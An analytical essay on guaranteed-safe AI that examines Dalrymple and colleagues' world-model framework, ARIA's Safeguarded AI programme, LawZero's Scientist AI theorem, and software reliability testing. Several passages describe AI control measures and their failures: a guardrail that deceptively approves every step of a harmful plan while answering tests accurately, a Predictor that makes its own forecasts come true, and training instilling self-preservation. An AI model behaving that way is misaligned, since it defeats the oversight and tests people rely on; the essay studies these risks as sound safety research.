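Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system in words and, in an appendix, in symbols. The verbal definition requires the specification to encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the verifier to guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. They also write that all future effects relevant to the specification "should be modelled (and – if feasible – conservatively overapproximated) by the world model". To overapproximate is to allow for more than can really happen, as the engineer did when she let p be anything up to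 one in 100,000.

A proof can show only that a system meets its specification according to its world model. Another of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease, and its specification limits the risk that an approved sequence has harmful uses. A verifier could prove that the system never approves a sequence that the model rates above the limit. Biologists would have to judge whether the model rates an unfamiliar toxin correctly, and no proof can settle how much risk is acceptable.

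The symbolic version defines four objects:

- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions;
- a world model m, which gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation, for each state and action;
- a specification ψ, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model;
- a verifier V, which computes or estimates ψ(π, m).

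A system is guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in a permissible set. For the 1,000-step machine, ψ could be the failure probability and the permissible set all probabilities up to 0.2%. The original certificate, which gave 0.1%, would then qualify, even though the real machine fails ten times as often. A model in which the machine never fails would also qualify. No symbol in this version stands for the real world, so the requirement to model all relevant effects appears only in the prose, and people have to judge whether a model meets it.

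Because m gives a separate set of distributions for each state and action, the sets are rectangular, as defined earlier. An engineer who doesn't know which oil is in the gearbox would get a bound of 19% instead of 10%, unless she included the type of oil in the state.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an "asymptotic guarantee" from the verifier, in which an estimate of the failure probability under the world model approaches the right value as computing time grows. At any given time, the estimate can still be too low. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and look for strong guarantees at level 8 and above, but only levels 9 and 10 provide a proven upper bound on the failure probability.

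### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if developers succeeded in building it. The ranking doesn't account for how hard each would be to build.

| Level | World model | What a certified probability is relative to | Who could find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no certified probability, only results on test inputs | Whoever notices the harm |
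| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator's predictions | Anyone with data to compare with them |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models | The distribution over models that it produces | A scientist whose own model gets too little credence |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The audited models | An expert who reads them |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | Those laws and the assumed starting conditions | A proof checker for the abstraction, experimenters for the rest |
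| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | The description of the system itself | Someone who checks the device against its description |

At level 1, the DNA screener's model might be a network that predicts whether a sequence causes disease. Laboratory data can reveal its mistakes about known families of pathogens. But there may be no data on a newly engineered toxin, and biologists can't read the network's reasoning to check it.

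Developers at level 2 can test the generator by checking that it gives sufficient credence to human-written models, such as those in the scientific literature. This test catches a generator that has missed known biology, but not one that has missed a mechanism nobody has described. The test also depends on how much credence counts as sufficient. If a published model gives a sequence a 50% chance of being dangerous, but the generator gives that model a credence of 0.1%, the model adds only 0.05 percentage points to the average risk.

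Level 3 is the first level at which someone could find an omission by reading the model. An expert who sees that a model treats two sensors as independent may remember that they share a power supply. But at one minute per variable, reading a model with 100,000 variables would take an expert about ten months of full-time work, and she would find only the errors she knew enough to recognise.

At level 4, a proof connects the model to a more detailed one. For example, the detailed model might track a warehouse worker's exact position, while the simpler model records only which one-metre strip he is in. He moves at up to 2 metres per second, so from the strip between 2 and 3 metres he can reach any point between 0 and 5 metres within a second, and the simpler model has to list all five strips as possible. The abstraction is sound if the simpler model always lists at least everything the detailed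 model allows. Any worst-case bound proved in the simpler model then also holds in the detailed one.

For the most ambitious version of level 4, the detailed model would be fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, since effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would then have to keep the system inside those domains. They expect the amount of computation to be a major obstacle. They acknowledge that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that scientists would have to infer from observations. For the DNA screener, a level 4 certificate would therefore rely on statistical inference for the most important question, whether a molecule is toxic.

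Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models, such as those engineers use to design aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, which seems too generous. A hand-written model of an aircraft doesn't come with a proof that it soundly abstracts physics, and it doesn't cover every possible world. By their own definitions, it belongs at level 3 if experts have audited it. Much of the practical record that makes the proposal credible comes from models of this kind.

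A level 5 specification must hold in every possible world, so it can't mention anything that depends on how the world works. It could include "never print a sequence on this list" but not "never cause an outbreak." Even the first rule is about the machine as its designers described it, and that description can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

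One system can combine several levels, with strong models of its engineering and weaker ones of the people around it. Its certificate is only as reliable as the weakest model. If a proof limits a robot's brake failures to one in a billion but a learned model of the workers is off by one in 1,000, the learned model's error limits how tightly the certificate can bound the robot's risk.

### Is the world too complex to model?

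Chaotic dynamics and complexity might make an accurate world model impossible even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, as they illustrated with their (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation.

The reply works only if the stated uncertainty is right. An engineer who allows for the wrong kind of error still gets a bound on the failure probability that is far too low, as in the example of the two sensors with the shared power supply. Allowing for every kind of error may make the bound too high to justify any useful action.

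An AI system can also satisfy a cautious specification in ways that nobody wanted. A grid controller with a strict limit on the probability of blackouts might disconnect the wind farms because their output is the hardest part of the model to predict. The controller would meet the limit, but the specification left out the other things people wanted from the grid.

These difficulties are smaller for tasks that need little modelling. A robot that installs solar panels and speaks to people only from a fixed script needs a much simpler model of human behaviour than a chatbot does.

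Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. They reason that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans with high reliability, which would require it to predict the world well.

This argument works against anyone who thinks both that the world is too chaotic to predict and that an AI system could take it over by careful planning. But an attacker needs much less accuracy than a certificate does. If a plan has 20 stages and the AI system's predictions go wrong 3% of the time at each stage, the plan succeeds with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, which is high enough to be dangerous. A certificate that limits the effect of model error to 0.1% over 20 steps needs a per-step error ε of 0.005%, which is 600 times smaller. The attacker also needs accurate predictions only for its chosen plan, which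 it can revise when something goes wrong, whereas a verifier has to cover every action the system might take.

The argument shows only that some system could have a good model, perhaps in a form no human could read or audit. If the only accurate model is inside a neural network, it is at level 1. An AI system can also do serious damage without a good model, for example by shutting down part of a power grid it misunderstands.

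Proponents' last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes these explicit. People who rely on tests assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use, often without writing this down. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to state the premises of their risk calculations, and regulators can dispute them. If an AI system's world model were published, outsiders could dispute its premises in the same way. This is probably the best argument for the framework with regard to model error, because a biologist outside the company might notice something its own staff overlooked. However, the model makes explicit only the assumptions it contains, so it won't list factors its developers forgot to include.

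Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably no method can ensure this. That may be true if "ensure" means a numerical guarantee about outcomes, because such a guarantee needs some account of how actions lead to outcomes. However, they also describe an alternative that needs no separate world model, in which researchers extract an interpretable policy from a neural network and prove properties of that policy directly. They think this might be easier where researchers can't build a good world model.

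Some proponents of guaranteed-safe AI expect that world models will often be simpler than policies, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Chess is a favourable example for them because people invented it and its rules are short and exact. For a hospital, neither the model nor the policy would be short, and these proponents acknowledge that which is easier in a given domain is an empirical question.

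### Guarantees about physical systems

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. He thought we could at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. He also doubted that anyone could measure the starting conditions well enough, or that AI would soon remove these obstacles.

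Dalrymple and colleagues agree with part of this. Their definition makes the guarantee relative to the world model, and they too say that starting conditions have to come from data. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, propose avoiding much of the problem by proving narrower claims, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, that an AI chip stops working outside a permitted region, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

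To prove that the synthesiser never prints a sequence on a list, engineers need a model of the machine. A proof that it never prints anything harmful also requires a model of human biology, and Dickson's objection has far more force against this broader proof. But the narrower claim leaves more of the risk outside the proof. The certificate would still hold if a buyer ordered a pathogen's genome in fragments too short to match the list and joined them in another laboratory.

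Someone also has to show that the machine in the laboratory matches the design in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building systems from simple components, such as sensors and memory devices, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. The guarantee then relies on assumptions about the physics of small devices, which engineers understand much better than the behaviour of a whole laboratory. The proof about tampering still depends on a model of what an intruder can do.

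For short periods, Dickson's view is closer to that of Dalrymple and colleagues than it first appears. Developers could deploy an AI system for a limited time and shut it down, or switch it to a safe mode, unless it passes verification again. Each proof then covers fewer steps, so model error has less time to accumulate, and developers can correct the model between verifications. The risks still add up. If the real risk is at most 0.1% each week, the risk over a year of weekly renewals is at most about 5%.

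Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If a monitor finds such signs, a trustworthy backup system would take over, because simply switching a system off can be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car. This is the framework's main defence against unforeseen errors in the world model, but it can work only if an error produces observable signs before it causes harm.

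### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched and first directed. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described the aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

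Much of the early money in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme went to theory. The programme's page lists 22 funded theory teams, which are meant to jointly define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. One team works on supermartingale certificates, and another is led by Vanessa Kosoy, who co-wrote the introduction to infra-Bayesianism. The languages are meant to let people "soundly over approximate" many application domains, so ARIA took on the most demanding part of the definition from the start.

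Other teams were to try the approach on real problems. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams across the UK received funding to develop quantitative safety guarantees. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This is close to level 3, since the people who run a supply chain can tell the modellers what the models leave out.

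ARIA then dropped two large parts of the plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part, which would have given one organisation £18 million to adapt advanced AI models to the gatekeeper workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that advanced models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of the applications work, which would have funded AI for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. ARIA says on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had hoped to show a safer way of deploying AI than open access to general-purpose chat models, but that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The nine existing projects were to run to their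 planned end.

Neither reason ARIA gave concerns the feasibility of world models. But the cancelled phase would have tested guarantees in settings where the physical world and human behaviour are hard to model, so the programme will now produce less evidence on the question on which Dickson and the framework's supporters disagree.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, succeeded Dalrymple as director and rewrote the programme's thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would build tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs, and would apply them first to cybersecurity. The new thesis keeps many of the earlier ideas about uncertainty. The new languages should still handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and Ammann describes the hoped-for planning tools as offering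 "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model".

One of her example specifications limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system had done nothing. This can make a certificate less sensitive to some errors in the world model. If a model of a supply chain understates the chance of a flood by one percentage point, and a flood would stop deliveries whatever the system did, the error cancels in the comparison. But the comparison is harder to check against data, because nobody can observe the same month both with and without the system's actions.

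Ammann also points out that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A small, trusted program can check a proof without anyone having to trust the AI that found it, but no such program can check whether a model of a hospital describes the hospital accurately. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people audit models by pointing out hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

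Cybersecurity is a favourable place to start because only a small part of the world has to be modelled. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), restricts the problem to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires". If engineers can specify everything the code is allowed to do, and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used formally verified software to control vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The software withstood expert teams' attempts to break in.

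The call excludes social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels (leaks through effects such as power use). ARIA acknowledges that these routes matter, citing estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other social engineering or compromised suppliers. By those figures, perfect proofs for all the world's software would not prevent most of the cost.

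A guarantee of this kind is usually a proof that the code always meets its specification, with no probability attached. This corresponds to a δ of zero in the model, so all the remaining risk comes from errors in the model and the specification. ARIA notes that the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real attack path, and the underlying hardware and software may not behave as the proof assumes. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, likewise calls it "genuinely hard" to get specifications and assumptions right for a real system.

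ARIA addresses such errors by paying an independent team to attack the results. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and verifying a component, one for attacks and one for review. The attackers can see the whole development process, and a successful attack shows the builders which assumption was wrong. If the attackers fail, that suggests any remaining flaws are hard to find, but it doesn't establish the probability that a later attacker will find one.

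By late 2026, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call allows them to run until the end of November 2027. ARIA's programme page lists no results from these projects yet, and no certified failure probability for a working system from the earlier ones.

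## The Scientist AI guarantee, stated relative to a posterior

ARIA's programme mostly relies on people to write or audit world models. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit led by Yoshua Bengio, wants a neural network to learn the world model instead. The core of its Scientist AI is a Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

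In July 2026 Bengio's team published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which contains a safety theorem bounding the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Both "probability" and "dangerous" have narrower meanings in the theorem than a reader might expect.

### What the Predictor learns

The guarantee starts from a prior over causal models. Each model is a program that specifies how the truth of every statement depends on other statements and on random noise, and the prior favours short programs. Updating the prior on a fixed dataset of n records, generated by the true process P\*, gives the posterior Pₙ. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly, so developers would train a neural network, Q, to approximate it.

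The researchers call Q honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the models and the data, and not on the effects those answers will have. Q can meet this definition and still give wrong answers.

Training data can threaten honesty, because a language model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. The Scientist AI would therefore record most text as a fact about who wrote what. For example, the dataset would contain the fact that a Flat Earth Society page stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards, and Q would separately estimate whether the statement is true. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would enter as facts about the world.

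The other threat is that training could reward a Predictor for making its own predictions come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then, playing for Brazil, throws the game. To remove this incentive, training must never reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers couldn't even choose between two versions of Q by checking which one's forecasts came true after release.

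The researchers also state this rule as a symmetry, which they call consequence-invariance. Suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, and Q's published forecast shifts the odds. If the prior treats up and down alike, a Predictor with the symmetry can't pull the number towards 10 from both above and below, because it would have to pull equally towards −10. It could still hold the number near 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. The researchers prove that Pₙ has the symmetry, but they leave open exactly how the formal property relates to the informal rule.

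### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Q on its own would answer any question. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software asks Q how likely a harmful event H is if it releases the answer, and how likely H is if it doesn't. The system's designers decide what counts as H. The guardrail then computes

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and withholds the answer if Δ is at least a threshold α. The software also looks for a forecast that stays accurate once people have seen it, since a forecast of a bank run could help to cause one.

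In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the figure is 1%, Δ is about 3.7, and the user gets no prediction.

Q approximates the average over the whole posterior, unlike the cautious bound, so the guardrail is less likely to block every action. But the average can be far too low, as it was for the 1,000-step machine.

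Comparing log-odds restores some of the caution for rare harms. Suppose H has a one-in-a-million chance if the system withholds the answer, and models with 1% of the posterior predict that releasing it makes H certain. The average rises to about 1% and Δ is about 9.2, which exceeds any sensible threshold. If H already has a 5% chance, the same models raise the average to 5.95% and Δ is only 0.18. The guardrail might then release the answer, although doing so adds almost as much risk as in the first case.

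### The theorem

The theorem concerns the whole deployment. For a Predictor Q, let

a(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | Q deployed behind the guardrail) − logit Pₙ(H | every answer withheld),

or 0 if the difference is negative. Q is dangerous if a(Q) is greater than a limit, A_safe, which the designers choose.

Training begins with a random network and continues with random steps, so different runs on the same data end with different Predictors. Let νₜ be the distribution of Predictors after t steps, over all possible runs, and ν₀ the distribution at the start. The training loss measures how far Q is from Pₙ and is zero only if they agree on every query. Divide the range of losses into bands of equal width, and define two quantities:

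- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band at the start of training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The proof adds up the bands, written B:

νₜ(dangerous) = Σ_B νₜ(B) × νₜ(dangerous | B)

≤ Σ_B νₜ(B) × C_bad × ν₀(dangerous | B)

≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ_B νₜ(B) = C_bad × R_shell.

The second line uses the definition of C_bad and the third uses that of R_shell. The sum in the third line is 1 because every Predictor is in some band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, at most one training run in a million produces a dangerous Predictor.

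The proof groups Predictors into bands by loss because training is supposed to change the loss. The theorem limits only how training changes the mixture within each band, not how much it moves Predictors between bands.

The inequality is easy to prove, so the strength of the result depends on how small the two factors are. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, which is a very weak condition. If one in a billion Predictors in every band is dangerous at the start, a C_bad of one billion is valid whatever training does, because no fraction can exceed 1. The bound is then 1, which every probability satisfies.

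The researchers argue that C_bad should be small because nothing in the training signal favours harm. Chatbots trained on users' approval do differ in this respect, since a manipulative answer may win approval. The researchers acknowledge that dangerous Predictors might happen to share some property that training does favour, but they expect the effect to be limited.

LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. One of those conditions is that R_shell and C_bad are small, but nobody can calculate either in practice. Red teams could refute a claimed R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, although a failed search would not confirm it. Sampling untrained networks would not help much either, because their losses are almost never as low as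 a trained Predictor's.

### Ten thousand errors at once

To show why R_shell might be tiny, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a mental-health chatbot with Q as its guardrail. H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. Suppose that this takes 100 critical turns with each of 100 users, and that Q has to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

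0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The researchers call the 1 in 100 figure illustrative and note that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the tiny result depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose that one Predictor in 1,000 underestimates how much harm flattery can do and therefore makes all 10,000 errors, while the others make each error independently 0.9% of the time. Each error still occurs in about one Predictor in 100, but about one in 1,000 now makes all of them. The two sensors with a shared power supply had the same problem. A neural network uses the same weights for every query, so we should expect some of its errors to have a common cause.

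The researchers expect a systematic error like this to conflict with what Q learns about paraphrases, implications and contradictions, which would increase its loss. The higher loss would reveal an incoherent view of flattery, but a coherent and mistaken one might go undetected.

An appendix replaces independence with a geometric argument. It treats Q's deviation from Pₙ as an arrow in a space with a huge number of dimensions, and calculates the share of the arrow's squared length that lies in the few dimensions that matter for a particular harm. If 100 of a million dimensions matter and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, the average share is 0.01%. If a Predictor is dangerous only when the share reaches 1%, the appendix's formula limits the dangerous fraction of Predictors to less than 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰. If the threshold is 0.02%, the limit is about four in a billion. The researchers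 warn that the result can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss, since Predictors may deviate much further in those directions.

### Dangerous according to Pₙ

C_bad × R_shell bounds the fraction of training runs that produce a dangerous Predictor. Even if Pₙ is exactly right, this is different from the probability that a deployed Predictor causes harm. Suppose A_safe is 0.1, and Pₙ gives H a 1% chance if the system withholds every answer. A Predictor could raise the chance of H to 1.1% without counting as dangerous. Averaged over training runs, the chance of H is at most 1.1% plus C_bad × R_shell, so lowering the second term from one in a million to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ hardly affects the total.

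All the training runs also use the same dataset. If it is misleading, every run aims at the same wrong target.

The theorem also uses Pₙ, not P\*, to decide which Predictors are dangerous. Suppose the dataset contains nothing about a new class of toxins, and Pₙ assigns a one-in-a-million probability to harm from releasing a recipe when the true probability is 30%. A Predictor that exactly matches Pₙ releases the recipe and does not count as dangerous. If Pₙ instead assigns too much risk to a set of answers, a Predictor that correctly assigns them low risk may count as dangerous.

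The researchers write that safety is relative to Pₙ "rather than an omniscient ground truth", and that their theorems don't establish whether Pₙ recognises the relevant hazards. They consider this definition an advantage because it replaces the usual question of whether training generalises to deployment with the question of whether Q gets close enough to Pₙ. Getting closer takes more computing power but no new data. However, computing power alone can't answer whether Pₙ itself generalises to deployment.

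For the theorem to say anything about harm in the real world, several other conditions have to hold, and the paper treats them differently.

| Claim or condition | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Prove it, given a valid C_bad |
| Pₙ has no preference between futures that the prior treats alike | Prove it |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Argue for it, without establishing it for any specific harm |
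| Q gets close to Pₙ on the queries it meets in use | Assume it |
| At least one causal model is correct | Require it, citing the Church–Turing thesis |
| As data accumulate, they reveal everything about the causal models that observable facts could | Require it |
| The prior is neutral, and nobody has chosen the data to steer Pₙ | Assume it, and exclude deliberate manipulation |
| With Pₙ itself behind the guardrail, a whole deployment stays within A_safe | Leave it for each deployment to check or assume |

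The condition on data concerns the limit of infinitely many records, so it gives no assurance about a dataset of a particular size.

### Is a correct program likely enough to matter?

A causal model is correct, in the paper's sense, if conditioning the prior on it reproduces P\* exactly, including which statements end up in the dataset. The prior gives every model some weight, so requiring a correct model to exist means assuming realizability. The researchers defend this assumption by noting that models can be programs of any length and by citing the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can carry out any calculation that follows a definite step-by-step procedure. Every known scientific model could therefore be one of their causal models.

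This argument falls short of what the guarantee requires. Known scientific models simplify the world, so being able to write them as programs doesn't make any of them correct. The thesis is about calculations, so it doesn't establish that nature follows a computable process either. This may not be a serious problem, because some program could probably approximate the true process very closely, and a close approximation may be good enough for a finite dataset. The prior weight of such a program is a bigger problem.

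There is a standard argument that even a tiny prior weight on the correct program is enough. If the correct program is L bits long and has a prior of 2⁻ᴸ, the prior as a whole gives any dataset at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that the correct program gives it. So if the posterior predicts each record from the earlier ones, its total log score is at most L bits worse than the correct program's. With an L of 1,000 and a million records, the average loss is at most 0.001 bits per record.

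But all 1,000 bits of error could come from mistakes about harm. If the posterior gives a harmful event a probability of one in a million just before it happens, and the correct program gives it a probability near one, the mistake uses about 20 bits. The limit therefore allows 50 such mistakes. A correct model of hospitals, markets and the people in them would be much longer than 1,000 bits. If it took a billion bits, the limit would allow 50 million such mistakes, which is probably more than the number of serious accidents any dataset will record.

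These are worst cases, and the posterior may converge much faster. Until it does, a shorter program that is right about common events and wrong about rare ones can hold most of the posterior, much as theory B did in the sensor example. A correct model that can be written as a program gets some prior weight, but that weight is useful only if the program is fairly short or the data include many events that distinguish it from competing programs.

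*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a related objection to the 2024 theorems about the cautious bound. Verifying realizability would require checking that the system's models describe the world accurately wherever harm is possible, and the essay argues that this is the same safety problem the guarantee was meant to solve. The objection applies to any guarantee about P\*. The 2026 theorem avoids it only because its guarantee is relative to Pₙ, and judging whether Pₙ is good enough raises the same difficulty.

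### Guardrail adequacy

Guardrail adequacy is the condition that a(Pₙ) is at most A_safe. It can fail even if Q copies Pₙ perfectly, because the guardrail evaluates answers one at a time. One answer might name an ingredient and another a temperature, each harmless without the other. A guardrail that takes earlier answers into account can block the second, but it may miss the connection if two people ask in separate conversations and then share the answers.

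Small increases can also accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, the odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A one-in-a-million chance becomes about 2%. For a fixed number of answers, the researchers suggest dividing a total risk budget among them. This requires a proven relationship between the risk of single answers and that of the whole deployment, which they leave to whoever designs a concrete system.

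The theorem's proof doesn't rely on adequacy, but the bound is unlikely to be useful without it. If Pₙ exceeds A_safe, Predictors very close to Pₙ probably do too. The lowest-loss band would then consist mostly of dangerous Predictors, R_shell would be close to 1, and better training would make a dangerous result more likely.

If adequacy holds and Q converges to Pₙ, the system becomes safe in the limit by Pₙ's standards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* presents this result as a fallback for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. The main theorem also bounds the danger from Predictors that haven't converged yet.

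### Steering and honest mistakes

The best argument for the design is that it tries to prevent a kind of error that ordinary testing handles badly. Suppose a harmful plan has 50 steps, and a guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful steps. If its mistakes are independent, it approves the whole plan with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a guardrail with the goal of making the plan succeed could approve all 50 steps and still answer every test question accurately. An honest guardrail has no such goal, so its test results are better evidence of how it will perform in use.

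Errors can also coincide without deception. If the dataset lacks a mechanism that all 50 steps rely on, Pₙ may misjudge every one of them. Training without consequences therefore removes one cause of coordinated errors, but the world model can still be mistaken. A mistaken world model is easier to deal with because nobody is trying to hide the mistake and new data can correct it.

The theorem covers only the Predictor. The same software could use Q to supervise an untrusted agent, and the researchers acknowledge that the combined system may pursue goals. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that no theorem about training can stop people from adding software that gives a Predictor goals, so preventing this is a matter of governance. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that new research could turn the Predictor into a capable agent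 without losing its safety guarantees. The July paper leaves the safety case for such agents to future work.

Other published criticism is about the programme as a whole. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that even a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agentic one, and that the proposed method has practical and theoretical weaknesses. The critics Wiblin mentions doubt that the approach would be technically sound in practice, and worry that it will arrive too late because other companies' models are advancing so quickly.

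LawZero's paper specifies what the step that sorts text into claims and facts must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for that step and leaves empirical validation to future work. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is meant to be a guardrail that estimates the risk of actions by other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

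## Checking the world model against the world

Pₙ, ARIA's audited models and the engineer's value of p all need evidence from outside the proof. The simplest evidence is a record of trials without a failure, and its strength is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. If that probability is below 5%, an engineer who has seen n successes can reject this value of p at 95% confidence. The borderline value satisfies

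e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The engineer with the 1,000-step machine needs 3 million failure-free steps to support a p of one in a million, and 300,000 to support one in 100,000. If a failure occurs during the test, she needs more steps.

A machine also has to be safer than claimed to have a fair chance of passing. The real machine, with a p of exactly one in 100,000, gets through 300,000 steps without a failure only 5% of the time, while a machine with a p of one in a million does so 74% of the time.

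Testing whole runs also takes 3 million steps, because supporting a failure probability of 0.1% per run requires 3,000 failure-free runs. A world model saves testing only when its parts take less testing than the whole. For the two redundant sensors, about 3,000 failure-free steps support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each, and multiplying the rates gives one in a million for both failing together. The engineer would have to watch both sensors for 3 million steps to check that joint rate directly, so the thousandfold saving comes entirely from assuming that the sensors fail independently.

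### Failure rates too low to test

Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Regulators of civil aircraft want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli replied that the calculated failure rate then depends on the versions failing independently, which nobody can confirm at such low rates without the same infeasible amount of testing.

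Evidence against independence already existed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people each wrote a program from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose the engineer starts with no view about p and considers every small value equally plausible. After t failure-free steps, the probability that the machine survives another s steps is t/(t + s). So after 300,000 failure-free steps, she should give even odds that it survives another 300,000. The probability of failure in the next 1,000 steps is 1/301, or 0.33%, and reducing that to 0.1% takes about a million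 failure-free steps in total.

Anyone who wants to claim much more than the test record supports has to rely on what they believed before testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual sources of such belief, including good development practice, experience with similar systems and formal proof, and found none strong enough to justify claims of ultra-low failure rates. Testing can still support more modest claims, such as one failure in 1,000 runs, which is enough for many systems.

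### Taking the worst prior

The engineer may have made up some details of her prior. In the earlier example she gave four values of p equal weight, and after 100,000 failure-free steps the posterior predictive risk was 0.21% per run. Her prior put 50% on values of at most one in a million. Perhaps that 50% is all she believes, and she filled in the rest only because Bayes' rule requires a complete distribution.

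Conservative Bayesian inference handles this case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), one of several studies of the method, describes a calculation that takes a few beliefs stated by the assessor, covers every prior that satisfies them, and reports the most pessimistic result. These priors form an ambiguity set.

Before any testing, the worst prior puts half its weight on machines that fail immediately, so the risk is about 50%. Running 100,000 steps without a failure rules out those machines. The worst prior then puts half its weight on a failure rate of exactly one in a million and half on a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. A rate much higher than the second would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a much lower one would add little risk. The failure probability for the next run is 0.38%, nearly twice the earlier average.

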